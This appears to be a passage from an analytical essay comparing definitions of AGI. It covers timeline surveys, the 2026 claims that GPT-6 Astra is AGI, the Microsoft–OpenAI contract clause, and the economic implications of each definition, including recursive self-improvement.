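An earlier follow-up, Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress*, avoided that problem by returning to some of the same researchers in 2019. Among those who answered both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the even-odds date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. But AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that Zhang and colleagues had reworded the definition of HLMI. The 14-year delay could mean that these researchers had become more pessimistic, or just that they were answering a different question.

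The 2024 survey continued the trend toward earlier dates. Its respondents expected HLMI in 18 years, or 2042, whereas those in 2016 expected it in 45 years, or 2061. Of the 27-year difference in waiting time, 19 years come from the earlier expected date and 8 from the time that passed between the surveys.

The 2042 date also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Its researchers think employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts samples. The answers were 21 months old when the results appeared, so they don't reflect any model released in 2025 or 2026.

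### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI, one for "weakly general AI" and a stricter one for the "first general AI system." Both require a single system to meet every criterion, so a collection of specialized programs would not count.

| Criterion | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test in text, at the level of an annual contest called the Loebner Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the machine |
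| Knowledge and reasoning | 90 percent on sentences that require common sense to interpret, and a math SAT score at the 75th percentile of students | An average of 90 percent on exam questions in dozens of subjects, with at least 75 percent in each |
| Further skill | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90 percent of programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
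| Physical ability | None | Assembling a complicated model car from written instructions |

In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The median for the second, stricter definition was therefore a little over four years later. Roughly 1,800 people had forecast the first question and 1,900 the second.

The model car requirement probably accounts for much of the difference, since current models already do well on exams and short programming problems. But several criteria change at once, so we can't tell from the two dates how much each one contributes. The weaker question is also harder in one respect, because it includes a learning criterion, the video game, that the stricter question lacks.

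Neither question requires a machine to hold a job or to cost less than a worker. A robot could assemble the car at enormous expense and satisfy the stricter question but still be far from HLMI, so the dates from Metaculus and AI Impacts are hard to compare. Both sets of dates have moved in the same direction, though. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, even for the version that includes robotics.

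### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. In spring 2026 it asked about a demanding form of AGI. To qualify, a system must outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

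The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median AGI date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which each group considered 80 percent likely. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

Removing the assumption would move the date for a 50 percent chance from 2050 to around 2057 or 2058. An overall chance of 50 percent corresponds to 62.5 percent (50 divided by 80) on the conditional forecast, which is halfway between the 50 percent the experts gave for 2050 and the 75 percent they gave for 2065. This calculation treats the panel's median answers as if they came from one person and assumes that the probability rises steadily between the two dates.

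The panelists were also predicting one another's opinions, because they were forecasting when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. An expert might think AGI will exist in 2040 but that most of her colleagues won't agree that it does until 2050.

A comment on *Introducing LEAP*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the panel, explains how easily readers can misunderstand such questions. The institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which a report by the institute first presented as the probability of rapid progress. But experts who were all sure that 23 percent of their colleagues would choose "rapid" could still consider rapid progress very unlikely. The institute changed the wording after criticism.

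The same panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent success, on METR's measure, by 2030. That is about 20 years before the experts expected AGI, which suggests that they think the definition's other requirements are very difficult.

Their date for the easier milestone already looks too late. By November 2026, leading models reportedly had a 50 percent time horizon of about a work-week. If their 80 percent horizon is still about a tenth as long, it is around four hours and would reach eight with one more doubling. Forecasters who underestimated progress on software tasks may have underestimated it elsewhere, but overcoming the remaining obstacles to AGI could still take the 20 years they expect.

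Who answers, and in what form, can evidently matter more than a large difference in the definition. The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, allows the machine to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost five times as much as a person. AI Impacts' definition of HLMI includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person. HLMI is harder in all these ways, although the institute compares the machine with better workers. Yet AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, while the institute's experts, who had seen more than a year of further progress, put AGI at 2050.

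### When the definition is the same

Giving everyone the same definition removes only part of the disagreement. Among the 2023 respondents who named a year for HLMI, answers ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 at the 85th, a spread of 43 years. For FAOL, the same range ran from 20 years to 200, a spread of 180. The median answers for the two definitions were 50 years apart, which is a little more than the spread for HLMI and less than a third of the spread for FAOL.

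A smaller survey from October 2026 shows how far apart researchers can be about the present. The news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), they answered as follows:

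- 22.3 percent said AGI already existed.
- 24.3 percent expected it within two years.
- 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9 percent said it was impossible.

46.6 percent thought AGI already existed or would exist within two years, and 66 percent within five, so the median answer was three to five years. Only 5.9 percent of the same people thought superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts in a wide range of fields, already existed. Raising the threshold from a well-trained person to this level reduced the number of people who thought it had been met by almost three quarters.

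Some of the disagreement about AGI may still be about the definition. One researcher could take "a wide range" to mean writing, coding and mathematics, while another could also include managing a project for six months. They would then need different evidence before calling a system AGI, even though they had read the same definition.

The rest of the disagreement is about the technology. A little over half of the Cybernews respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 percent thought existing methods were enough and 26.2 percent thought they might be. A shared definition would not settle that question. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even when they agree on what they are predicting.

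Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Portfolio reports that on the institute's panel questions, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of cases, while the median expert expected much less than the heads of the leading AI companies. A headline about when people expect AGI therefore needs to specify which people were asked as well as which definition was used.

### The dates together

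Comparisons between definitions in the table below are most reliable within a single survey or platform, where the respondents, their evidence and the method of combining their answers are most alike. The HLMI dates are conditional on no major disruption to science, and the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

| Definition | Respondents | Asked | Median or combined even-odds date |
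|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 21 attendees of AGI-09 | March 2009 | 2040 |
| 90 percent of paid tasks | Attendees of three AI conferences | Summer 2018 | 2043 |
| 99 percent of paid tasks | The same attendees | Summer 2018 | 2068 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL | AI researchers from the same pool | October 2023 | 2116 |
| HLMI | AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 |
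| FAOL | AI researchers from the same pool | December 2024 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Expert panel | Spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Superforecasters | Spring 2026 | 2047 |
| "Weakly general AI" | About 1,800 Metaculus users | As of July 2026 | August 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | About 1,900 Metaculus users | As of July 2026 | October 2032 |
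| Cybernews's AGI | 103 AI researchers | October 2026 | 2029 to 2031 |

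## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI had arrived, referring to the same model, GPT-6 Astra. Whether they were right depends mostly on how AGI is defined.

### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang made his first claim of the year in March, when he told Lex Fridman that AI could already start a company worth $1 billion. According to R&D World, he was thinking of something like an app that becomes hugely popular for a while and then "kind of dies away." He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

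Brockman was more cautious that spring. He described himself as "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, and expected it within a couple of years. He thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he added that text models would be enough to get there. His description of what AGI would do is easier to check than his percentage, which can't be used to measure OpenAI's progress since then because it was neither a probability nor a test score.

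OpenAI launched Astra on September 3. At the press briefing, Brockman said people might eventually look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide for themselves. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

He was vaguer just before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize, but it never came. He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold."

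In the spring Brockman had described what AGI would be able to do, but now he was predicting what other people would call AGI. The evidence for either is mixed at best. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether it can automate multi-step work. A system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer should score higher, unless these tests consist mainly of unusually hard tasks. As for most people's threshold, only 22.3 percent of the AI researchers in October's Cybernews survey said that AGI already existed.

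On September 6, Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He credited Astra and promised another 400,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, points out that Huang's post didn't mention the billion-dollar company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told her that Astra could build such a company in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, has done it. Huang had therefore declared AGI twice in six months without showing that any system had met the standard he accepted the first time.

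Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare that AGI had arrived. Huang clearly did, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips and Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion. This incentive is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

### The replies

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal for AGI researchers, published an evaluation of the two men's claims on September 10. It found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, so it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to a list of ten tasks by Miles Brundage and Marcus. It relied on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain by how they built it.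 The society acknowledged that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed components of general intelligence.

The evaluation also raises the question of which system the claims refer to. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known open question about the equations that describe fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and check it. The AGI Society treats the proof as relevant to what OpenAI is developing, but not as a demonstrated ability of Astra. A defender could reply that the plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter lets the company's models count together, but Huang and Brockman were talking about Astra.

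In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, doubted that Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that someone would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. One such example would refute the claim that Astra can do everything people can do. It wouldn't show that Astra falls short of a child's general ability, because a child who can't do something her classmates find easy still has general intelligence.

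Walsh also thought that ARC-AGI-3 measured only some parts of intelligence, and that because AGI is general, there will probably never be a single test for it. The ARC Prize Foundation didn't treat success at its games as proof of AGI either, although its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

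Rebecca Johnson, who studies the evaluation of AI at the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions themselves. What counts as "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and she objected that the definition ranks productivity above care and ethical judgment. She didn't believe that Astra was AGI, because she thought no definition was stable enough to judge it by. If so, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument supports leaving the question open better than it supports answering no.

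Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria on his and Brundage's list, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. They had asked for eight. Roytburg presents the list as a way of making the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but its items vary greatly in difficulty. They include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few educated adults could do, and tasks that most can do, such as laughing at the right moments in a movie or learning a new video game in a few hours.

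The consulting firm Forrester made a similar complaint, that several of the ten criteria look more like superintelligence than AGI. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reached the opposite verdict using Forrester's own criteria, written in August 2025. Forrester couldn't have tailored these criteria to Astra's results, because it wrote them a year before the launch, but it still did the grading itself.

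Ben Goertzel had used Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. He told Musser that it lacked a creative spark. That would count against Astra under a definition of AGI that required original discoveries, but not under one that required only the abilities of an ordinary adult.

### Astra under each definition

The table applies the main definitions to Astra as it stood after its launch. "Untested" means nobody has published the evidence the definition requires.

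| Definition | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mastery of language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Handles open-ended requests in words |
| "Emerging AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Met | ChatGPT already qualified in 2023 |
| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | No agreed set of tasks |
| Child-level, mental abilities only | Untested | No broad comparison with children of one age |
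| Child-level, including physical abilities | Not met | No body |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | No published score on the ten abilities |
| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Untested | Efficient at ARC-AGI-3 games, but other skills not measured |
| Eight of ten difficult tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met | One or two, by Marcus's estimate |
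| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Untested | No Remote Labor Index score; 9.6 percent on GDPx |
| Every task, better and more cheaply (HLMI) | Not met | Cannot do physical work by itself |
| A billion-dollar company (Huang, March 2026) | Untested | No known example |

Astra meets two of these definitions, but earlier models had already met both by 2023, and it doesn't clearly meet any of the others. This is a problem for Brockman's suggestion that people will date AGI to Astra, because anyone using the low thresholds would have to choose a much earlier model, and anyone using the high ones would have to wait for a later one.

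Some of the untested verdicts would probably be negative. Astra's published results don't show that it has the long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues require. When Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that can keep learning, Brockman replied that it was a detail whether a system remembers by changing the model's parameters or by writing notes, provided that it can learn and adapt to its user. Developers can supply much of what is missing by improving the harness, but only if notes count as memory.

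Whether Astra meets the economic definition is harder to guess. OpenAI's launch materials didn't formally claim that Astra was AGI and left out one of the company's own benchmarks of economic work, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Astra's low score on GDPx doesn't settle the question, because that test concentrates on difficult specialties. The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, and Astra has made progress there over GPT-5.6 Sol. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for Sol, and scored about seven percentage points higher.

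Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave Roytburg an example of a lack of autonomy. He asked GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Halperin was sure that AI had not reached the level of a well-educated adult, but his test doesn't show how much supervision Astra needs.

### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

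For several years, a declaration of AGI could have changed what Microsoft and OpenAI each owned and earned. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived, so the two companies had to agree on what would count as AGI. According to press reports, their 2023 contract set the threshold at systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. The announcement didn't name the panel's members, explain how the companies would choose them, state the definition they would apply or mention a profit threshold (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it had not changed (Willison, 2026). If the press reports were accurate, the profit threshold may therefore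 have remained in force.

The companies changed the terms again on April 27, 2026. The two announcements compare as follows.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
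| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total limit |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | OpenAI declares it, the panel verifies it | Not mentioned |

OpenAI (2026) says the payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," and Microsoft (2026) published a matching announcement. Neither company published the full contract, but Directions on Microsoft (2026), which analyzes Microsoft's business, concludes from this wording that the payments no longer end when AGI is reached.

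Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft a revenue share of $5 billion for each year before verification. Under the October terms, OpenAI would owe $15 billion less if the panel verified AGI at the start of 2027 rather than the start of 2030. That would have given OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. Under the April terms, the date doesn't affect the payments.

When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to Siegler, who cites The New Stack. The April terms had removed a financial motive for OpenAI to exaggerate, but also the only requirement that outside experts check the claim, so Brockman could say "we're there" without outside confirmation.

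Investors didn't treat the announcements as a turning point either. On the first trading day after Huang's September post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent, while those of the cloud company CoreWeave rose 15 percent. Luria attributed the gains among companies that depend on OpenAI to Astra itself, which had put OpenAI back in the lead. One day's prices can't separate the effect of Astra from that of the word "AGI", but they give no sign that the word mattered much.

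### Who sets the threshold

A government that wrote "AGI" into a law would face the same problem as Microsoft and OpenAI, and would have to decide whose definition to use. Aguilera Briones proposed a method for this in June 2026, called DAF-AGI. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on each of five questions:

- Can competent people agree on whether a system has passed?
- Does the definition require ability across many different fields?
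- Does it state whether the system has to act autonomously?
- Does it specify whom or what the system must match?
- Will the same rule give comparable results over time?

The definition in OpenAI's charter rates "partial" on all five criteria, partly because it doesn't specify cost or supervision. A definition that requires only better performance than humans at some set of tasks rates lower overall, with "low" for generality, autonomy and the comparison with people. It lets the person making the claim choose tasks that suit the system.

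The next step in the method is to ask who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't score these answers, because a definition can be sound even if its author profits from it. He also doesn't add up the five ratings, since a total would hide the disagreements that the method is meant to reveal.

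These questions are uncomfortable for nearly everyone involved in the 2026 claims. The October 2025 contract had outsiders certify AGI, but two companies with money at stake could rewrite the rule, and they did within six months. Marcus helped write the ten-task list, has a bet on it and estimated Astra's score himself. Forrester both wrote and applied its criteria. Huang's September post would not be scored, because the method excludes uses of the term that have no measurable content.

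Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and he says others still need to apply the method independently and compare results. Two raters might easily disagree about whether "most economically valuable work" deserves "partial" or "low." The answers to the questions about authorship and certification depend less on his judgment because they are mostly matters of record.

He also argues that countries need to be able to contest and revise definitions they import from foreign companies. A government could own its data centers and still regulate AI by a threshold that a foreign company wrote. Moving the decision to a national ministry wouldn't be enough, because a ministry can have its own interests, so he also asks for public review of domestic definitions.

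### Vagueness from a distance and on arrival

A definition's purpose determines how exact it needs to be. Aguilera Briones designed his method for official verdicts, which need a clear yes or no. He accepts that people can tolerate more vagueness if they only want a shared vocabulary, and can reasonably tolerate false alarms if they want an early warning of danger.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a related point by comparing AGI to the destination of a drive to the Bay Area. The Bay Area's lack of an exact boundary matters only on arrival, and the term is still meaningful before then. A driver leaving Chicago can head west before deciding between San Francisco and San Jose. Near the end she has to choose, and someone who asks whether she has arrived needs to know which city she meant.

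In the same way, "AGI" was clear enough to distinguish Goertzel's research program from work on chess computers, but it is not clear enough to settle whether Astra qualifies. That is why Huang and Brockman needed to say which definition they were using, but it doesn't mean, as some people conclude from the dispute, that the term never meant anything.

The driving analogy may make the remaining disagreement look too small. San Francisco and San Jose are about an hour apart by car, far less than the drive from Chicago. But in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the expected gap between HLMI and the full automation of labor was about three times as long as the expected wait for HLMI.

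## What each definition implies about economic and social impact

Arguments about the effects of AGI often change the definition partway through. A common one has three lines:

1. AGI will transform the economy.
2. This system is AGI.
3. So this system will transform the economy.

The conclusion follows only if "AGI" means the same thing in lines 1 and 2. People who accept line 1 usually have in mind a machine that outperforms workers at most paid jobs, while the system in line 2 may meet only a child-level standard. Philosophers call the mistake of switching meanings in this way equivocation. Hardly anyone would accept the argument with the definitions written out: a machine able to do most paid work will transform the economy, this system has the general ability of a six-year-old, and therefore this system will transform the economy.

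Someone with a low standard for AGI can truthfully say that it is here and that little has changed. But this is no evidence about a machine that can do most paid work, so concluding that AGI was never important is the same mistake in the other direction. For example, GPT-6 Astra qualifies as "Emerging AGI", but so did ChatGPT in 2023. Three years without an economic transformation are a good reason to think that "Emerging AGI" doesn't predict one.

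### Using the word early

Todd calls the claim that we already have AGI "rhetorically deflationary" because it invites people to ask why things aren't crazier if AGI is such a big deal. He wants to reserve "AGI" for human-level systems because he expects their effects to be different in kind. A system with a narrower range than a person's is a tool that makes workers more productive. A system that can do almost everything a person can do could work independently, which is more like adding workers to the economy. Electricity, computers and the internet kept growth steady at about 2 percent a year, and Todd thinks true AGI could speed it up.

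Defenders of low thresholds, such as the LessWrong writer who proposed "minimum viable AGI", have the opposite worry, that people who keep hearing "not yet" will miss how quickly AI is improving. Todd concedes that calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI would highlight how much more general it is than earlier systems. He also mentions AI policy researcher Helen Toner's view that AI will stay very uneven in its abilities long after it has begun to transform society. If she is right, people who wait for a system that matches humans at everything won't call anything AGI until years after that transformation has begun.

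Both sides predict how listeners will react, but neither offers evidence for its prediction. Someone who wants to warn people can avoid both risks by naming the ability, for example by saying that AI can now finish a week of programming work without help.

### From ability to impact

A system can meet any of the main definitions of AGI and still have little effect on the economy. How much more has to be true for it to have a larger effect depends on the definition.

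| Standard | What the system can do | What a large economic impact also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Child-level | About what a child can do | Much higher ability at some kinds of paid work, or continued learning up to an adult level |
| Cognitive | Match an adult across mental abilities | Low cost, many copies, reliability on long projects, adoption, and robots for physical work |
| Learning | Acquire new skills as efficiently as people | Opportunities to learn the jobs, then everything a cognitive standard leaves out |
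| Economic, read as ability | Outperform people at most paid work | Low cost, many copies, legal permission and adoption |
| HLMI | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | Enough machines, legal permission and adoption |

Running more copies of a child-level system can't make up for the abilities it lacks. A million six-year-olds couldn't keep a company's accounts, so such a system would do little paid work, however cheap it was, unless some of its abilities were far above a child's.

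Even if a system matches an educated adult, its economic impact depends heavily on what it costs to run and how many copies the available chips can support. An employer who pays someone $40 an hour won't replace her with a system that costs $400 an hour to run, but might at $4. In an economy with 100 million workers, 10,000 full-time copies would add 0.01 percent to the workforce, and 50 million would add 50 percent. The system may also be unable to finish long projects reliably, and without a robot it could design a kitchen but not install one.

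A system that meets a learning standard might start as a trainee in every occupation. Its impact would depend on whether employers let it practice and whether developers can transfer what one copy learns to the others. If they can, a month of training could produce a million bookkeepers, whereas a million people would each need a month of training. Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't require such copying, but copying could matter more to the economy than learning speed.

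Economic definitions come closest to implying an impact, but they don't guarantee that anyone will use the machine. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call research "automatable" when AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. They note that companies might still employ human researchers because adoption is slow or because regulators require it. OpenAI's definition guarantees even less about use because it doesn't mention cost, so a machine could meet it and still be too expensive for employers.

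In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor read OpenAI's definition differently. They think whether AI outperforms people at most work is a fact about the world, because it depends on how people choose to use AI. For instance, an AI can't outperform medical researchers if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. They consider it a category error to try to answer the question by testing a system in a laboratory.

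On this reading, a system that met the definition would certainly have a large impact, but nobody could know that it did until people put it to work. Nilsson avoided the problem by asking only whether machines could replace workers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test can show what society will permit. But "category error" is too strong, since employers test job applicants before hiring them, and a good test predicts how well they will do the job.

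### Transformative AI

Another way to avoid the gap between ability and impact is to define the technology by its impact. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced the term "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky defined roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

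The term "transformative AI" is useful because it names what most people care about. It also rules out the first error, because transformative AI transforms society by definition, and anyone who claims it has arrived has to show that the transformation has happened.

A disadvantage of the economic definition is that people can recognize only afterwards that a technology has met it. Suppose a technology raises an economy's growth from 0.5 to 2.5 percent a year. After one year, the economy is about 2 percent larger than it would have been, which a good harvest might also explain. After 80 years, it is nearly five times as large as it would have been. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the industrial revolution was like this, with annual growth that averaged below 3 percent but mattered because it lasted so long. Todd adds that the definition doesn't help people predict which systems will turn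 out to be transformative.

It is also hard to say how large a change must be to qualify. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Open Philanthropy found that most people misunderstood the term at first, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution".

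Sarma and colleagues report that forecasters often substitute something measurable, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. If growth rose from 2 to 20 percent a year, the economy's doubling time would fall from 35 years to just under 4. People would notice that quickly. But a forecaster who uses this threshold would miss an equally important change that took a century.

Karnofsky's more detailed criteria, which LessWrong's *Transformative AI* reproduces, consider ability as well as effects. One starts with AI being able to do everything human scientists do to develop another technology, without their help. People can look for this ability in advance, but they again have to ask whether it will have the expected effect.

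### Transformation without generality

AI could transform society without being general. A system might be excellent at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs, and Todd likes the term "transformative AI" partly because it covers this case. Research on AI itself gets the most attention, because better AI could speed up the development of still better AI. The AI Futures Project treats automated coding and automated AI research as separate milestones, and both could come before AI that can do most jobs.

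The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues examined what this would take. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating by itself, with no increase in human researchers or computing power. The loop has three steps:

1. More capable AI increases the effective amount of research.
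2. More research produces more efficient methods of training AI.
3. More efficient methods produce more capable AI with the same computing power.

Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1 percent. For step 2, the researchers use a long-run value that allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then:

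research gained from capability × efficiency gained from research × capability gained from efficiency > 1

If the product is below 1, progress slows unless someone adds people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues set the value for step 2 at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For step 3 they use 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The value for step 1 must therefore exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point gain on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

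The actual gain per point seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the gain per point has been rising and might pass the threshold soon.

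The conclusion depends heavily on rough estimates. The researchers also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once all methods are included, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, so a 9 percent gain would be enough. But OpenAI says the share of its research computing that goes to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may be growing much faster than the calculation assumes. If they grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold doubles to about 31 percent. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which companies can spend on more chips.

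Forecasters disagree about when AI will be able to do this research. Todd gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to automate it by the end of 2028. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60 percent chance that by then a system will be able to build its own successor unaided. Todd suggests counting research as automated once losing the AI would slow progress more than losing all the human researchers, which is probably an easier standard to meet than Clark's. Yet Todd gives the lower probability, so the difference in definitions can't explain their disagreement.

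A self-sustaining loop might still leave most of the economy unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help with other valuable work. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and much more slowly at tasks that need judgment or data from the physical world. Economic transformation would then depend on whether narrow progress leads to broad progress. This might happen if, for example, a narrow system discovered how to build models that learn efficiently on the job.

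The loop could also run briefly and stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computing needs to zero, training still takes half as much computing power as before. Further progress has to come from the other process.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AGI as a milestone

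Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reaching AGI would not be a turning point under any definition. Berkman Klein Center's *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) calls treating it as a milestone for transformative AI "seductive but misguided". They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which had clearly worked and affected the war almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognize and to have no immediate impact.

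Their main reason is diffusion, the process of people and businesses adopting a technology. Someone has to turn a capable model into products that suit each industry. Companies have to train their staff and reorganize their work, and governments have to settle what the law allows. Diffusion took decades for electricity, computers and the internet. As AI makes some tasks cheap, people will also move to tasks it can't yet do, so Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect sudden mass unemployment.

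Even long-run forecasts of economic impact are uncertain, because the slowest parts of an economy can hold back the rest. If AI made half of all work free, and people needed the products of both halves in fixed proportions, total output could at most double until the other half improved.

AI as Normal Technology makes a similar argument about danger. It distinguishes capability, or how well a system solves tasks, from power, or how much it can change its surroundings. A model that knows how to make a bank transfer still can't move money without access to an account. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep limiting AI's power however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to do so. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI has no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety.

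One reply is that a very capable AI might help with its own adoption, for example by rewriting a company's software and learning how it operates. Sarma and colleagues add that competition between companies and between countries would make adoption more urgent. These arguments are weaker against legal liability and public opposition, which a more capable system could not remove through engineering alone.

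Another reply is that AI doesn't have to spread through the whole economy to have a large effect. Writing in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI companies to automate their own work quickly because they are lightly regulated, keen on new technology, and already trying to automate their research. This could happen even if hospitals and schools change slowly.

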